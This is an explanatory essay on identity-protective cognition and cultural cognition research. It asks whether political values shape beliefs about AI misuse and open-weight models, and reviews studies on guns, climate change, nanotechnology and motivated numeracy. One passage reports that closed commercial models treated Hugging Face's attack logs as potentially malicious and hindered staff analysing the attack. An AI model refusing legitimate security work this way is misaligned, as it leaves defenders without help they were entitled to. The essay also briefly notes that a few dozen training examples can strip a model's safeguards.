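# Identity-protective cognition and the influence of political values on beliefs about AI risk

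## What is identity-protective cognition, and why might it matter for AI?

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency of people to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether the conclusion fits the views of their group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues use it, rather than ignorance, to explain why Americans disagree about the facts of gun violence and climate change as well as about what to do. Kahan (2017) argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that the people who are best at avoiding scientific errors disagree the most on such subjects.

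Identity-protective cognition may matter for AI because people who disagree about who should hold the most capable systems also tend to disagree about facts. Some people want central control, with the most capable AI kept by a few supervised companies or public bodies. Others want wide access, usually through open-weight models, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines as models whose trained weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) outsiders can download, run and adapt. The developer of a closed model keeps it in-house and can test and monitor it closely, as CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026) explains. One would expect a disagreement about power to follow people's politics, but it is odd that beliefs about misuse divide the same two camps. Advocates of central control tend to say that misuse is likely and hard to defend against, and advocates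 of wide access tend to say the opposite.

Two factual questions matter most. The first is misuse uplift, or how much an AI system adds to a malicious person's ability to cause serious harm beyond what existing tools allow. The second is the offense-defense balance, or whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms become rarer and milder when the balance shifts toward defense, and more likely or more damaging when it shifts toward offense.

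Suppose an AI model can find security flaws in the software a hospital runs. If no existing tool can find those flaws, and hospitals need months to install repairs, releasing the model to everyone gives criminals several months to break in. Restricting it to a few supervised companies, which can warn the hospitals first, then looks sensible. But if free tools already find most of the same flaws, or the hospital's technicians can run the model themselves and repair the software before anyone attacks, restriction prevents little harm and deprives the technicians of something useful. Which of these conditions hold is a factual question, but the answer gives one side a strong argument in a dispute that is largely about liberty, equality and the proper reach of the state.

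It is easy to find published writers whose beliefs about AI's dangers match their views on government intervention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI's dangers are unlike those of earlier technologies, and he leans toward letting the government stop companies from selling products it judges too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with him on both points. They argue that automated tools for finding software flaws surpassed human experts years ago and ended up strengthening defence because anyone could use them. They also argue that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, regardless of what a model can explain. A serious attempt to stop capable models from spreading,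 they say, would need licences and limits on open weights, which they regard as a lasting expansion of state power over what people may build and publish.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar pairing in August 2026, when his company released a new open-weight model. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He proposes countering bioweapons with wide distribution and tighter rules on the physical production of harmful materials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*. On the opposing side, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the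 short term. It strongly emphasizes checks before release because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out.

People who disagree about open-weight AI models can use the same event to support their views. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial models, which treated the logs as potentially malicious. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that supporters of open weights see this as the clearest example of why they are right. Someone worried about misuse would more naturally point first to the attack.

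Some people hold beliefs about open weights that don't all favor the same side. Gomes accepts that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards, but he still opposes restricting open weights and would build controls into chips instead. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists spreading power among the benefits of openness, but says that such benefits do not decide whether a developer should release any particular model. Published advocacy is also a poor sample of opinion, because people who fear misuse and concentrated power about equally have a harder essay to write and may not write it.

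### From Douglas and Wildavsky to Kahan

The anthropologist Mary Douglas held that communities tend to blame their misfortunes on conduct that breaks their own norms. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to American disputes over pollution and nuclear power. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan reduces their theory to two claims. The first is that particular beliefs about danger support particular ways of life, because people feel entitled to restrict and censure whatever they think harms the innocent. The second is that people gravitate toward the beliefs about danger that support their own way of life. Someone who sees commerce as a source of injustice will readily accept that industry is doing serious damage, while someone who admires commerce and self-reliance will be slow to accept it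 because restrictions on industry would follow.

So no group is simply more fearful than another, because each worries about different dangers. The AI dispute is somewhat similar. One side worries most about terrorists and criminals, and the other about monopolists and overbearing governments. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg's essay treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all.

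Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, descent or office determines what a person may do. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first attempts to measure these outlooks, using surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents with a separate scale for each worldview. Later researchers found that the scales had poor internal consistency, and that the same respondent could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, a combination about which the theory predicts nothing definite.

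Kahan's research programme, cultural cognition, holds that people's values shape what they believe about risks and related facts. It replaces Dake's scales with two continuous ones, which run from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism. A person's position on the two scales represents their cultural worldview, or preference about how society should be ordered, and falls into one of four quadrants. Respondents agree or disagree with thirty statements in the long version of the survey and twelve in the short one, and their answers determine their position.

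Kahan also gave a different explanation of why values and beliefs go together. Douglas and Wildavsky had said that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs help their way of life survive. Many social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to treat a group as having purposes of its own. Kahan looks for the cause in individuals. People get friendship, esteem and material help from their groups, so they have a motive, usually unconscious, to believe what the group believes.

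Kahan, Dawson and colleagues explain in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that an ordinary citizen faces the same risk from climate change whether he is right or wrong about it, because his vote, purchases and conversation have too little influence to alter the climate or the law. But if he disagrees with his friends about it, he may lose their trust, his standing in the community, or even his livelihood. It is therefore reasonable for him to fit the evidence to the group's position. When everyone does this, however, a democracy is slower to recognise the dangers it faces. Identity-protective cognition is a kind of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

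The argument has two limits when applied to AI. First, Kahan and his colleagues stress that very few facts become symbols of group loyalty. Americans do not divide along group lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, or over the radiation from mobile phones. The theory therefore explains little about views on AI misuse unless those views have become such symbols, which is an empirical question. Second, regulators and the heads of AI companies can change the outcome, so the claim that mistaken beliefs are harmless to the believer does not hold for them in the same way. They may also have more standing to lose than an ordinary member of the public.

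### Where libertarians, egalitarians and statists fit

People who argue about AI talk of libertarians, egalitarians and statists rather than using Kahan's terms, such as "hierarchical individualist". Some of the everyday labels match his scales better than others.

Libertarians are the easiest political group to place on the worldview scales. They belong toward the individualist end of the individualism scale. Eleven of the seventeen statements in the long version of that scale mention government, mostly critically. Libertarians could fall anywhere on the hierarchy scale. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the cowboy in cigarette advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects wives, children and ranch hands to keep to their places. A programmer who wants a minimal state and rejects traditional sex roles is just as libertarian, but is an egalitarian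 individualist.

One end of the scale is named after egalitarians, but the scale fits them less closely than the name suggests. Most of its thirteen statements concern race, discrimination and the roles of men and women, and two concern the gap between rich and poor. None is about whether a handful of firms should own a powerful technology, though many egalitarians object to such ownership of AI.

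Kahan has no scale for statism. The communitarian end comes nearest, since one of its statements is that government should advance society's goals even if this limits individual freedom. But someone who favours village cooperatives may be strongly communitarian and distrust the state, while someone who wants a powerful army and police force but no welfare programmes would score as an individualist on many of the statements. Dake's older hierarchy scale came closer to statism, with items on military preparedness, police wiretaps and the efficiency of centralized production that have no equivalent in Kahan's scales.

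The gap is awkward because central control can mean control by a public body or by a few supervised companies, and distrust of the state differs from distrust of companies. Kahan's individualism scale sets government against markets, so a person who distrusts both does not fit on it easily. Such people are not rare in this debate. Narayanan, in slides on AI as a normal technology, tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism and objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate both corporate and government power. Zuckerberg is also suspicious of central control, but his politics are different, and he appeals to liberty and free enterprise.

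Cultural cognition therefore makes no clear prediction here. The theory usually holds that people who are both egalitarian and communitarian worry most about the hazards of industry, so they should find claims about AI misuse easy to credit. But if the remedy leaves the technology with a few rich companies, the same values give them a reason to resist. Sorting people into left and right does not remove the difficulty. Kahan and colleagues note that hierarchical individualists tend to be conservative and Republican and egalitarian communitarians liberal and Democratic, though people with strong worldviews are often not very partisan. Douglas herself complained that the worldview scales felt American, and Kahan suspects that they would perform poorly abroad if merely translated. Much of the argument over open-weight models concerns Chinese developers and countries with little computing power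 of their own, and we can learn little about opinion in those places from the scores of American samples.

### Four explanations of a match

Suppose a survey finds that people who favour central control also rate misuse as more likely. Identity-protective cognition would produce that result, but so would several other processes.

Values can distort beliefs when a person starts with a view about how power should be distributed and weighs the evidence on misuse to suit it. The pressure to do this may come from a group, as Kahan says, but people with no group to please can still show solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Money can have the same effect. A commentator in The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of press opinion on Zuckerberg's essay, says that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive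 one. A belief reached in any of these ways may still be true. The objection is that the person would have reached it whatever the evidence had been.

*Beliefs produce the policy preference.* Someone with no strong views about the state studies the hospital case, concludes that attackers gain more than defenders, and comes to favour central control. Their values and beliefs then match because they reasoned well. Most participants would describe themselves this way. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson grew out of, presents its policy advice as following from a view about what kind of thing AI is. A survey correlation cannot show whether such a description is accurate, because it would look the same whether the beliefs or the policy preference came first.

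*A belief about AI risk and a policy preference can both come from shared sources and trust.* A young engineer who joins a company where everyone thinks misuse is the main danger and everyone favours licensing may pick up both opinions from colleagues, without either opinion causing the other. Similarly, a person who trusts the security services will tend to believe their warnings and to accept giving them more authority. A party cue, a signal from a political leader or party about which position its supporters hold, can also lead people to adopt a belief and a policy together. Kahan found a correlation of this kind. Americans who said they knew about nanotechnology also rated guns and nuclear power as low risks. He concluded that a third influence explained both, since learning about nanotechnology was unlikely to have made guns seem safer.

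*People state beliefs they do not hold.* Expressive responding is giving a survey answer that shows loyalty to one's side rather than what one believes. For example, an opponent of licensing may tell an interviewer that AI adds nothing to a terrorist's abilities without believing it. Advocates may do something similar for tactical reasons. Someone who opposes central control on principle, but finds that audiences care more about safety, may be tempted to argue that misuse is negligible and leave the principle out. The apparent disagreement about misuse is then partly or wholly about something else. New evidence about how much AI helps people cause harm will not change what such people say, because their statements were not based on their beliefs about that question.

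## What did studies of guns, climate change and nanotechnology find?

Much of the evidence for cultural cognition comes from four studies by Kahan and his colleagues. Two are surveys. In the other two, the researchers randomly varied what people read, which allows firmer conclusions about cause. All four use the worldview questionnaire, so the reliability of their findings depends on its quality.

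### How researchers measure a worldview

Respondents mark how strongly they agree with a series of statements. The individualism scale includes the statement that the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives, and the opposing statement that government sometimes needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves. The hierarchy scale includes statements that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights and that society would be better off if wealth were more equally distributed. The researchers reverse the scores of statements that lean toward equality or community, so that a high number always means a more hierarchical or individualist answer, and then combine the answers on each scale into a single score.

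Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, measured hierarchy with twelve statements and individualism with eighteen. People who scored above the sample's average on both scales counted as hierarchical individualists, and those who scored below it on both counted as egalitarian communitarians. Because the labels are relative to the sample, the same person could count as an egalitarian in one sample and a hierarchist in another that leaned further toward equality.

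People in that study answered the statements on each scale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for hierarchy and 0.83 for individualism, much higher than for Dake's older scales. A high alpha shows that the statements have something in common, but not necessarily a worldview in Douglas's sense.

The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues have developed questions that rival Kahan's. In one comparison, a sample of Americans answered Kahan's questions and rated how much danger each of ten hazards posed to them personally, then answered the rival questions some months later. After adjustment for demographic differences, Kahan's scales explained a medium share of the variation in beliefs about climate change, which by the usual statistical convention means at least about 13%. They explained a small share, meaning at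 least about 2%, for gun control, abortion, Ebola and plane crashes. For the other five hazards, including pesticides and food additives, they explained less than about 2%.

So worldviews left most of the disagreement unexplained, even on climate change. The figures may slightly understate the influence of worldviews. Kahan usually asks about danger to society, and someone may believe that climate change will ruin other people's lives but not their own.

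One set of Jenkins-Smith's questions, a refinement of Dake's approach, explained more than Kahan's scales did. It reached the "small" threshold for all ten hazards and the "medium" one for four. In another set, people rated short paragraphs describing ways of life, and this set was better at telling individualists from hierarchists. No set was consistently best at predicting which groups would be more worried. Several questionnaires show some link between values and beliefs about risk, which supports the theory, but the strength of the link depends on which questionnaire is used.

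Kahan's two scales also may not measure two separate things. Douglas treated the dimensions as separate, and the four quadrants make sense only if many people are hierarchical without being individualist, or the reverse. In Kahan's early American samples, the correlation between the scales was about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It later rose to about 0.4 and sometimes above 0.5, and other researchers found 0.74 in one American sample. At a correlation of 0.74, most people fall in two opposite quadrants, and the scheme starts to resemble the ordinary division between left and right.

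The wording of some statements is also a problem. About three-quarters of the individualism statements drew more agreement than disagreement, compared with under a quarter of the hierarchy statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so part of an individualism score may reflect that habit. Many of the individualism statements are also complaints about government, and people who endorse them could be expected to doubt the dangers that governments propose to regulate. A critic can fairly say that the questionnaire partly measures the opinion it is supposed to explain.

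### White men who fear less

American surveys had repeatedly found that white men rated many dangers lower than women and minorities did, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that the effect had less to do with being white or male than with the way of life that some white men were defending. They surveyed 1,800 people on topics including the environment, gun ownership and abortion, according to a news report, *White male fearlessness is explained* (2007).

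The researchers found that the effect of race and sex on beliefs about risk depended on a person's worldview. Kahan describes the result in *Key Insight*, a post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. White men who were both hierarchical and individualist, less than a sixth of the population, were so sceptical of the dangers that they lowered the average level of concern among white men as a whole. Once the researchers took account of them, the gap between white men and everyone else, known as the white male effect, disappeared. Among egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical communitarians, white men were no less worried than anyone else.

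For example, suppose seven white men in ten rate a danger at 3 out of 4, as their neighbours do, and the other three rate it at 1. The average for white men is then 2.4, so a survey that reports only averages will make white men look less fearful, although most of them are not.

Kahan's explanation is based on social roles. In a community with traditional ideas about men and women, a man may earn respect as the armed protector of his household. If guns make the household less safe, he has been endangering the people he claims to protect. His wife may share his worldview, but she doesn't have that role, so she has less to lose by accepting that guns make the household less safe. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the study, traces the effect to norms that assign roles by race and sex.

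This explanation fits the results well, and better than the suggestion that gun owners simply know more about guns, which would not explain why the same men also doubt environmental dangers. But the study recorded opinions people already held. Identity-protective cognition is a claim about how people treat evidence, so to observe it, researchers have to give people evidence and see how they respond.

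### Judging experts by their conclusions

In a 2011 study of 1,500 American adults, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and the law professor Donald Braman described a fictional scientist with a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each participant then read one of two passages from a book attributed to him. One passage said that climate change was well established and dangerous, and the other said that it was too early to tell. The participants then decided whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

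Participants' answers depended heavily on what the scientist had concluded. When he called climate change a serious danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. The gaps were broadly similar in size for similar scientists who wrote about carrying handguns privately, and smaller for those who wrote about burying nuclear waste.

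Because the researchers assigned the passages at random, differences in the scientist's qualifications cannot explain the result. The result also suggests how two people on opposite sides can both sincerely say that most experts agree with them. If each counts only the scientists who share their view as experts, each will find a consensus on their own side. In the survey part of the study, the two groups held different beliefs about what most scientists thought, and neither was consistently closer to the published reports of the National Academy of Sciences.

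People can discount a scientist in this way without protecting an identity. Someone who is already confident of the answer may reasonably think less of a scientist who gives a different one. Even so, the finding is relevant to any technical dispute in which the public has to take somebody's word, such as whether an AI model would help a terrorist, which hardly anyone can test for themselves.

### More knowledge and more disagreement

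In 2012, Kahan and six co-authors tested whether such disagreements shrink as people learn more science. They surveyed 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. The respondents also answered factual questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved numerical problems that measured how well they could reason with quantities.

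People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and numerical skill were very slightly less worried about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if public doubt came from ignorance. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numerical skill. These overall figures combined two opposite trends. Higher scores went with slightly greater concern among egalitarian communitarians and with less concern among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups differed most among their highest-scoring members.

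The study is strong evidence against the idea that ignorance divides Americans on climate change, but weaker evidence about what does divide them. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks, so skilled reasoning may not be the cause. Kahan later tried to isolate the effect of reasoning with an experiment on motivated numeracy, in which people were given figures to interpret.

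### Nanotechnology, the closest precedent for AI

Guns and climate change were long-standing political disputes when Kahan studied them, and most of his respondents would have known which side their friends were on. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was less familiar. When Kahan and his colleagues ran their survey in December 2006, 53% of respondents had heard nothing about it and another 28% had heard just a little.

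Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly approved of it. Some commentators concluded that everyone else would approve of it too as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published version of the study, calls this idea the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan's team expected the public to divide instead.

They tested the two predictions on about 1,850 adults from a national online panel. Roughly 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and a paragraph about its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and the use of invisible monitoring devices. The order of the two paragraphs was random. Everyone then said whether the risks would slightly or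 greatly outweigh the benefits, or the reverse. The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

Kahan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 4, on which a higher number is a more favourable view of the technology:

| Group | Definition only | Definition and two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
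| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information made almost no difference to the overall average, so the familiarity hypothesis failed. But the information affected the groups differently. Among people who had read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had read both paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24. Similarly, liberals were more favourable than conservatives with the definition alone but less favourable with the full information.

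The effect was small. A change of 0.16 in the average is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step along the scale. The informed condition had about 350 people, so the four worldview groups averaged fewer than a hundred members each. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they check for a difference only in the predicted direction. The result for the individualism scale was significant at the usual 5% level, but the result for the hierarchy scale was significant only at the looser 10% level. The table also suggests that people were divided mainly by how individualist they were, since hierarchical communitarians became less favourable by exactly as much as egalitarian communitarians.

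The gap between white and Black respondents was also wider among those who had read the paragraphs, at 0.74 compared with 0.35. This gap grew more than the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Kahan and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory because race and worldview are correlated. It is equally consistent with some other difference between the groups, such as how much they trust industry or government to keep them safe.

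The team argued that the earlier polls misled people because those who had learned about nanotechnology were unusual to begin with. They estimated that a white man with a doctorate and a fairly individualist outlook had a 63% chance of knowing at least something about it, compared with 10% for a Black American who was otherwise average. The first group's approval is therefore a poor guide to how the second will react. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier write-up of the experiment by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, reported that people's immediate emotional response to nanotechnology explained more of the variation in their beliefs than anything else did.

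The study is the closest precedent for AI because it measured opinion at an early stage. No politician or campaigner had told most of the participants what people like them thought about nanotechnology, yet reading two balanced paragraphs produced some division. If the same is true of AI, a survey that finds no cultural division over misuse today does not rule out division later, and accurate information may not bring people's views closer together.

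The comparison with AI has weak points. The paragraphs participants read mostly described a familiar kind of industrial hazard, for which the theory makes a clear prediction. The researchers did not ask them to imagine criminals using the technology, or to weigh that danger against the power of the companies that would otherwise control it. Many people have now used AI, so they do not start from a two-sentence definition as the participants did. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted.

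Kahan and colleagues thought that nanotechnology might become politically divisive, as nuclear power had, but not that this was inevitable. It never became a major cause for either American party. The changes in opinion seen in the experiment did not occur on any noticeable scale outside it.

### Most risks do not divide people

Nanotechnology is typical in this respect. Kahan's group regularly asks Americans to rate long lists of dangers and compares the average rating of each with the ratings from different cultural groups, as in another *Key Insight* post from the Cultural Cognition Project. The groups differ widely on climate change and guns, but little or not at all on medical X-rays, fluoridated water, the magnetic fields around power lines and genetically modified food.

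People can worry about a hazard without dividing over it. Among the Americans who rated ten hazards for themselves, more than half considered pesticides and food additives at least a moderate danger, about the same share as for climate change. Yet Kahan's scales explained almost none of the variation in the ratings of pesticides and food additives.

The theory as Douglas and Wildavsky stated it does not easily explain this. Large companies profit from making pesticides, so egalitarians should fear them and individualists should dismiss the risk. Kahan argues that whether a belief becomes a sign of group loyalty depends on the history of the particular issue.

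Kahan's best example compares two vaccines, for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses can spread through sex, and health authorities recommended vaccinating children against each. Most American parents heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their child's doctor and accepted it. The HPV vaccine was introduced in 2006 for girls only, and its manufacturer campaigned for state laws requiring it for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of it through political news, as a fight between religious conservatives and their opponents, and they divided along the same lines. Kahan thinks the HPV vaccine would have caused little dispute if parents had first heard about it from their child's doctor.

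The comparison is persuasive, but it explains the outcome only after the fact. The two vaccines differ in many ways, and nobody can rerun the introduction of either. The explanation is also slightly hard to reconcile with the nanotechnology experiment. If people divide only when a belief has come to signal which group they belong to, the participants who read about nanotechnology should not have divided, because beliefs about it did not yet signal that. Perhaps worldviews alone produce a slight division, which a public fight then makes firm. That would fit both results, and it would mean that the conduct of companies and politicians matters more for AI than anything in the technology itself.

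### Do worldviews cause beliefs about risk?

All of these findings come from the United States. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, reports that Kahan's American scales are less consistent and predict beliefs less well in other countries. One reason may be that statements about equal rights or government interference bring to mind particular American arguments. A British respondent who relies on the National Health Service may interpret a complaint about government differently than a Texan does.

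Lord therefore wrote new scales for the United Kingdom. He interviewed people about how they understood the draft statements, tested a revised set on 190 respondents, and gave the statements he kept to a nationally representative sample of 1,533. The final version has nine statements on hierarchy and six on individualism. People's scores were related to their beliefs about risk in broadly the expected directions, even after he controlled for their left-right political position. This is some of the better evidence that the theory describes more than American party politics, although getting it required a new questionnaire.

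Researchers usually measure worldviews and beliefs about risk at the same time and assume that the worldview came first. Lord then tested this assumption in a study of 594 people by trying to change some people's worldviews and seeing whether their beliefs followed. He reminded some participants of their own death, which psychologists have argued makes people hold more tightly to their values, and exposed them to material designed to make them more egalitarian. If worldviews cause beliefs about risk, this group should have worried more about the environment.

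Their beliefs about risk did not differ from those of the control group. But their worldview scores did not differ either, so the material had not made them more egalitarian. The result does not count against the theory, because the supposed cause never changed.

People form their ideas about authority and equality over many years, and a short text is unlikely to change them. The experiments on experts and on nanotechnology avoid this problem by varying the information instead of the values. They show that people with different worldviews react differently to the same text, but they cannot show that worldview causes the difference. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians also differ in race, sex and party, and any of these could explain part of it.

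## Is it motivated reasoning or ordinary updating from different starting points?

When people with opposed values respond differently to the same information, they may be protecting their standing in a group. They may also be reasoning honestly from different starting beliefs or different ideas about whom to trust. The experiments on experts and nanotechnology could not distinguish between these explanations. Kahan later ran a stricter test, in which people had to interpret a table of numbers that had only one correct reading, whatever they believed beforehand.

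### The motivated numeracy experiment

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results supported. Some participants read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes by giving it to one group of patients and not to another, then counting how many in each group got better or worse. One version of the table looked like this, with the numbers that Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, repeat from the original:

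| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In such a table, the patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse. Of the 298 who used it, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not. But most people conclude that the cream helps, because the 223 patients who used it and got better far outnumber the 75 who used it and got worse, and also outnumber the 107 in the smaller group who got better without it. Kahan's team chose the numbers so that both of these quick comparisons give the wrong answer.

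Other participants saw the same four numbers in a story about guns. One row was for cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and the other for cities that had not. The columns counted the cities where crime had fallen or risen. Each story came in two versions with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer without changing the arithmetic. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

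Participants also answered nine short problems that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with quantities. The researchers measured political outlook by party and ideology instead of worldview, though they report that the same pattern was stronger with the worldview scales.

The experiment tested two explanations of public disagreement about facts. If people disagree because they understand science poorly, the most numerate should read the gun table correctly even when they dislike the answer, and liberals and conservatives with high numeracy scores should disagree less than those with low scores. Kahan's theory predicts that liberals and conservatives with the highest scores will disagree most, because being able to do the arithmetic gives them an extra way to reach the answer that suits their side.

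The task was so hard that 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Political outlook made no meaningful difference when the table was about skin cream. Of the highest-scoring tenth, 75% answered that version correctly, but only 57% did when the table was about guns.

In the gun versions, people read the table more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not. Kahan's team used a statistical model to estimate the difference in their chance of answering correctly. It was 25 percentage points among people who had solved three of the nine problems, and 45 points among people who had solved seven.

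The gap widened because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer was welcome. When the table showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than less numerate liberals. When it showed that the ban increased crime, the difference was only 11 points. Among conservatives, the difference was 21 points when the table showed that the ban increased crime and 3 points when it showed that the ban reduced crime. The 11-point and 3-point estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

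Kahan attributes the pattern to when people stop thinking. Everyone starts with the quick comparison. If they like the answer, they accept it and misread the table. If they don't, numerate people check it by doing the division and find that it was wrong. Less numerate people may also want to reject the answer, but they don't know how to check it.

The gap widened by an estimated 20 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 36. Only about a tenth of the sample, roughly 110 people, solved seven or more problems. They were spread over four versions of the table, which leaves fewer than 30 highly numerate people of all political outlooks in each. The model also uses everyone else's answers, but its conclusion about highly numerate partisans depends on a small number of such people.

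The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) question whether the result would support Kahan's theory even if it were solid. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, they argue that his explanation involves a motive to reason but no motivated reasoning. In his account, numerate participants who dislike the first answer work harder, without twisting the evidence, and the extra work leads them to the truth.

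Surprise could also make people work harder. A shop assistant who counts the till and gets a figure far from what she expected will count again, even if she has no stake in the result. If the figure looks right, she'll stop, even if she has made a mistake. Similarly, someone who honestly believes that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to check a table that seems to show the reverse.

Another result from the experiment makes this more plausible. Setting politics and numeracy aside, people were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan's team had not predicted this, and they suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban not to work. If expectations can affect accuracy that much, they could also explain some of the gap between liberals and conservatives, who have different expectations about gun bans.

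### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have used the name "motivated numeracy effect" for two separate findings from the experiment. The first is that people misread a table more often when the correct answer is unwelcome, and the second is that this bias grows with numeracy.

Published tallies of the replications conflict, partly for this reason. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four earlier attempts as successes. Two of the original researchers, Kahan and Ellen Peters, ran one of these with 1,596 people. Nurse and Grant ran another with 504 Australians, using a table about climate change. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts the Australian study as the only independent success, against six failures and three mixed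 results.

One of the six failures, Ballarini and Sloman's (2017) *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, started a public dispute. The study found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numerate people were more prone to it. In emails reproduced on a statistics blog under the title *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected that the study had too few participants, too little variety in numeracy and political outlook, and too different a design to count as a failed replication of his. Sloman conceded that the sample was much smaller and included few conservatives, but replied that each participant had solved more problems and stood by the report.

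Kahan was right about that study. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, Brandt's guest post on Kahan's website, reports that 1% of the study's 66 students were conservative. Brandt points out that giving each student more problems helps researchers compare problems, but it does little to help them compare liberals with conservatives when there are hardly any conservatives.

Connor and colleagues had a larger sample, though they planned for 1,600 people and could afford only 746, most of them British. Their political table was about whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalisation among recent immigrants. They measured political outlook with Kahan's two worldview scales. They replicated the first finding, that participants were less accurate when the correct answer went against their worldview, but not the second, because the bias was no larger among numerate people.

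That study is weak evidence against the second finding. Connor and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only an effect much larger than the one they estimated, which was close to zero. Their numeracy test was also too easy to separate able people from very able ones, as the average score was 5.4 out of 7. Every participant spent ten minutes researching the subject online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they read it.

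Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, did not find even the basic bias. They gave 1,114 people tables about subjects that divided Americans, such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. Reviewers disagree about the results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). Stagnaro and colleagues call them mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list the study among those that did not find the effect of numeracy.

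The replication by Stagnaro and colleagues best addresses Kahan's objections. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that an American research organisation selects at random from the population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough for a fair test. Each participant saw a table that used the original study's numbers for one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

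People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political identity. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same margin whether or not the answer suited their political identity. On Kahan's theory, that margin should have shrunk or disappeared when the answer did not suit them.

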